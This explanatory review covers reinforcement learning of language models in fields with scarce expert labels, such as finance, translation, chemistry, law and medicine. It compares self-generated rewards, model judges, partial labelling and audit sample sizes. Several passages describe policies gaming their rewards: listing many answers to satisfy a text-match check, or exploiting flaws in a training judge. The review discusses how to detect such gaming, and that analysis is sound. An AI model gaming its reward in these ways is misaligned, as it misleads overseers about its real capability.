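Calculating a profit margin is close to an ideal case for voting. If a company has revenue of $800 million and an operating profit of $120 million, its operating margin is 15%. Rollouts with division errors might give 12%, 18% or 1.5%, but the vote will probably still give 15%. If most rollouts use the net profit of $90 million instead, the vote will give 11.25%, which is wrong even though the division is correct. Companies listed in the United States tag the figures in their annual reports in a machine-readable format, so a program can often compute the right answer without a new label from an accountant.

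Market forecasts don't need expert labels either, because they can be checked against later prices. *FinSMART* (2026) trains a model to judge whether financial news is good or bad, with a reward based on how the market moved. Unlike a patient's outcome, a single price movement can be used to score all eight rollouts, whatever they predicted.

Luck makes share prices a noisy reward. Suppose a share rises after good news 55% of the time and falls the other 45%. A correct reading of the news then earns the reward 55% of the time, and the opposite reading earns it 45% of the time. Even a model that read every headline correctly would need about 400 headlines before its success rate was two standard errors above chance. It would need more if many of the headlines came from the same week, since a market crash can lower the share prices of good and bad companies together.

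*FinSMART* argues that GRPO suits noisy signals because it compares rollouts with one another. That helps when a reward is hard to calibrate, but it doesn't remove the noise in share prices, because every rollout about a headline is scored against the same price movement. If the share fell by chance, all the correct readings are marked wrong. Training on the same data again repeats the mistake, because the recorded price movement doesn't change. *Alpha-R1* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to select trading signals, calls financial rewards "verifiable yet noisy" and points to recent work that also checks the reasoning.

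Financial advice can't be checked against a price. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) trains on a model judge's scores, without correct answers, and warns that gains may come from adapting to the judge's preferences. *FinanceHarness* (2026) trained a system to research financial questions and write reports, using 172 machine-generated questions, without human involvement in producing the training data. Generated rubrics supplied 60% of the reward, and a judge's assessment of the report and the research behind it supplied the rest. Training added 0.4 points, which the paper treats as a refinement.

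Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard reduced the expert work instead. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, they trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a four-part rubric for a model judge. The reward combined the rubric score with a measure of whether the search found the answer.

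A plain reward of 1 or 0 gave different scores to the rewrites in only 6.5% of the groups of eight, so the other groups gave GRPO nothing to learn from. The combined reward gave different scores in 44% of the groups and improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7% over the simpler rewards.

The paper says the method doesn't need a correct answer for each question, but the search measure checks for passages that contain the correct answer. The experiment used Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, so it doesn't show that 100 expert grades are enough for financial documents.

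### Translation comes closest to removing the labels

Some of the best evidence for self-generated rewards comes from translation, even though it lacks the short answers that voting requires. In *SSR-Zero*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 13,130 English and Chinese sentences without their translations. The model wrote 16 translations of each sentence and scored each one from 0 to 100. The reward was that score divided by 100, plus 1 if the format was correct.

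For comparison, they trained the same model with rewards from COMETKIWI, a reward model trained on human ratings of translations. The table shows scores on two automatic measures of translation quality, averaged over three test sets.

| Reward | Chinese to English, COMETKIWI-XXL | Chinese to English, XCOMET-XXL | English to Chinese, COMETKIWI-XXL | English to Chinese, XCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
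| The model's own scores | 82.1 | 92.6 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| COMETKIWI | 83.4 | 92.4 | 83.9 | 89.6 |

Yang, Zheng and colleagues average the two measures and conclude that the human-trained reward did slightly better. But its whole lead comes from the measure in its own family. On the other, self-scoring was slightly ahead in both directions, so the fairest reading is a tie. (Results for a second human-trained reward, COMET, match the paper's figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro digit for digit, which is probably a copying error.)

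Training seems to have taught the model more than the form of a translation, though form accounts for a good part of the improvement. Showing the untrained model a single example translation produced about three quarters of the XCOMET gain from Chinese to English and half of the gain from English to Chinese. Two bilingual annotators rated 200 translations in each direction and scored the trained model higher than the standard instruction-tuned Qwen, with 85.7 against 82.9 out of 100 from English to Chinese and 91.1 against 89.7 from Chinese to English.

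The model had presumably been trained on a lot of Chinese and English text before this, so it could recognise a good translation more reliably than it could produce one. Results varied in languages where the model was weaker. After training on Kazakh and Gujarati sentences, its COMETKIWI score for English-to-Kazakh translation rose from 16 to 79, but its score for English-to-Gujarati translation rose only from 15 to 23.

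Professional translators also worry about errors that don't show up in an average score. In an English contract, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A translation that renders it as "careful thought" could be fluent but get the clause's meaning wrong. The tests in *SSR-Zero* don't cover contracts.

### Chemistry and the widest test

Chemists often write molecules as lines of text. Ethanol and acetic acid react to form ethyl acetate, which is CC(=O)OCC in this notation. The string CC(=O)(O)OCC looks almost the same, but it gives one carbon atom five bonds, and carbon normally forms four. A model can present that impossible molecule with a fluent explanation, and a judge that focuses mainly on the prose may give it full marks.

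A program can count the bonds in a proposed molecule and reject an impossible one, but this check can't establish whether a possible molecule is the right one. CCO passes, for example, but it is ethanol, one of the ingredients. Ethanol can also be written as OCC, so a program has to convert the strings to a standard form before it counts votes. Even then, the rollouts may agree on a product that no laboratory would obtain.

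In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) covered at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics, psychology and chemistry. They took university-level exam questions written by experts and removed the wrong options, leaving the correct one as a reference answer. By their estimate, simple rules can check only 45.4% of such answers. They therefore used a reward model to compare each response with the reference, after training it on 160,000 verdicts from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

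They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions and tested it on 6,000 others:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Learning to reproduce the reference answers | 23.1% |
| Reward from a simple text match | 24.2% |
| Reward from the trained reward model | 31.2% |

Accuracy roughly doubled in each broad group of subjects, from science to the humanities, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on one field. In a separate experiment, increasing the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions lowered accuracy with the text-match reward from 26.2% to 16.9%, but raised it with the reward model from 30.8% to 35.0%. The text match gave a 1 whenever the reference answer appeared in the response, so the model being trained may have learned to list several possible answers.

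This study still relies on expert labels, in the form of reference answers, and the reward model only makes them easier to use. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that this model accepts.

### Do the judges agree with practitioners?

Su and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o on the multi-subject questions, with a kappa above 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But this compares two models with each other, and both had the expert's answer. It shows that they can check a response against a reference answer, which is much easier than judging legal or financial advice without one.

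Hu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge of which of two pieces of legal reasoning was better. It agreed with the combined human verdict 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.756. That is encouraging, although how far it applies to lawyers depends on the annotators' legal training. Agreement on which argument is better also doesn't establish that either is sound.

Tests with answers set by experts are a more reliable check on the trained model. On the causation task in LegalBench, a collection of American legal tasks, some designed by experts, the model trained by Hu and colleagues scored 96.4%, the highest of any model they tested. The scores are consistent with a test of 55 questions, which would make the final gain from reinforcement learning only two questions. On judicial ethics in New York State, the model scored 68.8% and GPT-5.1 scored 83.6%, although the model had beaten GPT-5.1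 on Chinese cases. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower score to their model's smaller size, but the different legal system may also matter.

None of these tests replaces a direct comparison between training on expert labels and training on a self-generated reward.

| Study | What happened to the expert labels | Direct comparison with expert labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Dai, Xu and colleagues, law | Answers kept, preference labels dropped | No, every run used known answers |
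| Hu and colleagues, law | Moved into court documents | No |
| *FinanceHarness*, finance | Removed from training | No |
| Bansal and colleagues, search for finance | Reduced to about 100 graded rewrites, plus existing answers | No, the simpler rewards also used existing answers |
| Yang, Zheng and colleagues, translation | Removed from training | Yes, with a reward model trained on human ratings |
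| Su and colleagues, many subjects | Moved into reference answers | No, there was no self-generated reward |

Ma and colleagues also directly compared the confidence reward with true answers in their cybersecurity experiment, and the confidence reward did worse once all the labels were available.

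## How much expert input is still needed?

Every system described so far relied on experts, if only for the final test. A hospital or law firm that can afford only limited expert time therefore has to decide how to use it. Its experts could answer some of the training questions, write the grading criteria, judge cases where the model seems unreliable, or build the final test.

### What the first few thousand labels buy

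*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different numbers of correct answers. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics tests and three tests of other subjects.

| Training problems | Correct answers used | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 by majority vote | 0 | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labelled | 1,000 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
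| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 by majority vote | 1,000 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 with TRAPO | 1,000 | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labelled | 4,000 | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 with TRAPO | 4,000 | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45,000 | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Training on 1,000 correct answers gave a slightly higher mathematics score than training on majority votes for 45,000 problems, and training on 4,000 correct answers came within 2.4 points of the full set. Simply mixing labelled and unlabelled problems helped little. Adding 3,000 majority votes to the 1,000 labels lowered the mathematics score, and the best of four such mixtures raised it by only 0.6 points.

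TRAPO is meant to identify which votes can be trusted. On each pass through the data, it records the share of rollouts that match the label or, for unlabelled problems, the vote. It then keeps the unlabelled problems whose record resembles the labelled average. If the labelled average goes from 30% to 50% to 70%, an unlabelled problem that goes from 35% to 50% to 65% has a cosine similarity of 0.997, while one that goes from 60% to 40% to 20% has 0.76. The votes were far more accurate on the problems most like the labelled ones. But the method can't rule out a shared misconception, because a wrong answer that gradually became more common across rollouts would produce the same rising record as a right one.

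With 4,000 labels, 9% of the full set, TRAPO beat full labelling by 0.1 points on the mathematics average, which is impressive for so few labels. The abstract says it won on every benchmark, but the paper's own results show it behind on two, the 2024 AIME and AMC.

Other studies report similar reductions in labelling. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, report that training with 10% of the labels beat full supervision. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few labelled answers to decide which reasoning to keep, and reports accuracy comparable to using 10 to 15 times as many labels. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, started a reward model on 15% of the human preference labels and retrained it on its own most confident judgements. It performed nearly as well as a model trained on all the labels.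 Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that including some ground-truth answers made training on a judge's scores more stable.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where these models already know a great deal. A model that knows little about a medical specialty may need more labels.

### Predicting the missing rewards

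*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the labelled questions to predict rewards for the rest. The untrained policy first answers the labelled questions, and a program marks each rollout right or wrong. The system stores every question, chain of reasoning and final answer as a point in a graph, and links each question to its own rollouts and to the seven most similar questions. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, then learns to predict whether a rollout is right.

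During GRPO, the system links each unlabelled question to the seven most similar labelled ones. A rollout for an unlabelled question gets a reward of 1 if the network estimates a more than 50% chance that it is right, and 0 otherwise. Labelled questions keep their true rewards.

With labels for 20% of the questions and Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, the network correctly predicted 83.8% of rewards on held-out questions. The comparison method based its predictions on the seven nearest labelled questions.

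| Subject | Nearest questions | MemReward's network |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.5% | 87.1% |
| Question answering | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 77.5% | 83.8% |

These percentages overstate how well the network judges rollouts, because most of the untrained policy's rollouts were wrong. The precision and recall that Luo and colleagues report for their validation questions imply that only about 24% were right, so calling every rollout "wrong" would have been about 76% accurate. The same figures imply that the network rewarded about 9% of wrong rollouts and failed to reward about 30% of right ones. That is a gap of about 0.61 on the earlier measure, enough for the policy to learn something. The network's accuracy was lower during training, between 75% and 77%.

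The next table gives the trained models' average scores on ten benchmarks.

| Policy | 20% of labels, rest discarded | MemReward | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.7 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 77.6 | 79.4 |

The headline claim is that MemReward reaches 97.3% of the fully labelled score on Qwen2.5-3B, but training on only the labelled fifth of the questions reaches 95.6%. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining gap that MemReward closed, which was 39% on that model and 69% on the smaller Qwen. Rewarding the rollouts in which the policy was most confident scored 72.6, which was worse than discarding the unlabelled questions.

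Luo and colleagues also varied the share of true rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, with predicted rewards for the rest:

| True rewards | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.0 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 79.1 |

Five times as many labels added 2.1 points. This is the clearest published curve of accuracy against labels, and it is nearly flat.

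One of the paper's experiments raises doubts about why the method works. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, flipping half of the predicted rewards at random lowered the score by only one point, to 67.1. Flipping half of the rewards makes them random, so they carry no information about whether an answer is correct. Yet this run scored 4.4 points higher than the one that discarded the unlabelled questions. Luo and colleagues credit the true rewards on the other fifth of the questions with keeping training on course, but both runs used those rewards, so they do not explain the gap on their own. Perhaps the larger set of questions kept the policy from memorising a small one, or perhaps Qwen again gained from random rewards. Accurate predictions seem to explain only a small part of the gain on that model.

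The 20% figure also leaves out the labels used to choose the best version of each model. Training used 1,108 labelled questions, and this validation step used another 2,217. If both are counted, MemReward needed about 43% as many labels as full supervision.

### Which questions should an expert answer?

An obvious plan is to send experts the questions on which the model's answers vary most. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using labels for 20% of about 17,000 mathematics problems and majority votes for the rest. They averaged scores over six tests.

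| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, most scattered answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by their method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Expert labels on randomly chosen questions did about as well as no expert labels, and choosing the questions by uncertainty was no better. This was largely because of wrong votes on the 80% of questions without expert labels. Results improved when the researchers dropped those questions and trained only on the labelled ones. Their own method also discards many questions whose votes it rates as unreliable, so its advantage comes only partly from better choices of which questions to label.

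To measure how much a label would change training, they calculate GRPO's advantages twice, once with the correct answer and once with the vote, and take the distance between the two lists:

value of a label = √ Σ (advantage with the correct answer − advantage with the vote)²

For eight rollouts, this gives:

| Rollouts | Value of a label |
|---|---|
| The vote is right | 0 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
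| Five share a wrong answer and none is right | 2.83 |
| Five share a wrong answer and two are right | 5.28 |

A label is therefore most useful when the model produces the right answer but gives a wrong one more often, as when two rollouts out of eight correctly give acute porphyria and five give appendicitis. Calculating the distance requires the label, so two small classifiers estimate it beforehand from the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. The classifiers learn from the labels bought so far. On the smallest model, the method matched full labelling with 40% of the labels.

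The second row of the table matters a great deal in medicine. Because all eight of Li and colleagues' rollouts misdiagnosed the woman with the weak hand, a physician's label on that group would have taught the policy nothing. To correct a mistake that the model always makes, the physician would have to write an explanation for the model to imitate or supply a text that contains the missing fact.

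The timing of labels can matter as well as their number. Li and colleagues benefited more from official answers when they used them after the pseudo-labels instead of before.

### A hundred graded examples

Experts can also write grading criteria, which a model judge can then apply to any number of answers. HealthBench relied on 262 physicians for its criteria, while Bansal and colleagues built their rubric for rewritten search questions from about 100 graded examples.

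For each rewrite, the experts saw the original question, its correct answer and the passages that the search engine found. They gave the search result a grade of 0, 1 or 2 and explained it with four more grades on the same scale. The rubric gives those four the following weights:

- keeps the meaning of the question: 0.35
- keeps the important names, dates and terms: 0.25
- adds words that narrow the search: 0.25
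- is a single clean line: 0.15

The rubric score is the weighted sum of the grades, each divided by 2. A rewrite with grades of 2, 1, 1 and 2 scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The judge's scores had to agree with the experts' grades before training began. The rubric score made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the final reward, and a graded measure of the search results made up the rest.

| Method | Answer found in the top three results |
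|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on a hit-or-miss reward | 68.0% |
| Trained on the graded search measure | 71.9% |
| Trained on the search measure and the rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The reported improvement of up to 6% compares the last row with the second, where the model trained with the hit-or-miss reward did worse than using no model. The useful gain is therefore about two points over leaving the question unchanged. The rubric seems responsible for that gain, and its exact weight made little difference. Two judges that were not used in training also preferred the answers based on the rubric-trained model's searches, which makes reward hacking less likely.

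The experiment didn't include a model-written rubric for comparison, so it can't show whether the experts' judgement was worth paying for. The printed criteria are general enough that a model might well have written them. Bansal and colleagues describe them as a pilot version, to be replaced with experts' own criteria in a specialist field. The nearest evidence comes from Ye, Yue and colleagues, who found that a model trained with model-written medical conversations and criteria did worse than one trained with physicians' material.

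### Can a team without labels tell that training is going wrong?

A team can watch several signs during training without any expert labels, but each of them also has a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Possible failure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward near its maximum | The rollouts agree on wrong answers | The model has learned the questions |
| Rollouts become alike | Correct minority answers have disappeared | The model makes fewer random slips |
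| Replies change sharply in length | The policy has found a flaw in the reward | It has dropped padding or covers more of the question |
| All rollouts for most questions get equal rewards | Training has stalled | The questions have become too easy |
| An outside judge's score falls as the reward rises | The policy is exploiting the training judge | The judges have different tastes |

Some automated checks give firmer evidence of failure. On multiple-choice questions, a program can shuffle the options and ask again. If a model answers B both times, although B now stands for a different diagnosis, it has given two different answers to the same question. A program can also generate dose calculations with known answers. Passing such checks proves little, because a model can choose the same diagnosis however the options are ordered and still be wrong every time.

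In Wang, Lu and colleagues' runs with majority voting, the share of correct votes fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply. This was the most useful warning they found, but measuring it requires correct answers, as does He and colleagues' Model Collapse Step. A labelled test set therefore remains necessary, even for a method that trains without labels.

### How large does the test have to be?

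If a model answers a share p of n randomly chosen questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70% accuracy, this gives:

| Labelled questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12.7 points |
| 200 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 4,000 | 1.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Two hundred questions would be enough to detect a drop from 70% to 40%, but not a slow decline of three percentage points.

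Testing both versions of a model on the same questions makes a change in accuracy easier to detect if few answers change. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the newer version gets eight wrong that the older one got right, and two right that the older one got wrong. Its accuracy has fallen by 3 points, but the margin of error is about 3.1 points, so the drop could be due to chance even with so few changed answers.

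The team also needs one set of questions for deciding when to stop training and another for the final test. If it compares 20 versions on the same 200 questions and keeps the best, that version's score will be partly due to luck. Some labels will also be wrong, and paying a second physician to check each one roughly halves the number of questions the budget can cover.

### The errors a small audit misses

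An overall accuracy of 70% counts every mistake equally. A physician would care far more about a tenfold overdose than about a wrong answer on the usual age at diagnosis, and the overdose may be much rarer. The table shows how easily a random sample can miss such an error, even if reviewers recognise it whenever they see it.

| How often the error occurs | Chance that 200 replies contain none | Chance that 1,000 replies contain none | Replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
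|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | Almost 0 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 90% | About 30,000 |

If 200 replies contain no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A service that answers 100,000 patients a year could then give 1,500 of them dangerous advice.

Reviewers also miss errors. A single annotator in Cecil and Freedman's study found 21% of the errors. At that rate, a reviewer who read 200 replies once would have about a two in three chance of missing every instance of an error that occurs in 1 of every 100 replies.

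Random sampling is also a poor way to find errors concentrated in a small group of patients. In the earlier example, 5% of questions concerned rare diseases, and accuracy on them fell from 30% to 10% while the overall score rose. A random audit of 200 questions would include about ten of these, so the fall would appear as a change from three correct answers to one. If the team chose 100 of its 200 questions from rare diseases, the margin of error for that group would shrink from about 28 points to 9. The team could still estimate overall accuracy by weighting the rare group at 5%.

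The same approach suits babies under three months, drugs with a narrow safe dose range and any other group in which experts expect serious mistakes. To find dangers they don't expect, physicians can try to provoke bad advice, for example by mentioning an allergy only late in the conversation or describing an emergency in casual language. They can also look for high-reward replies that seem wrong, because the policy may have learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. Such searches can find errors that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but they can't show how often patients would encounter them.
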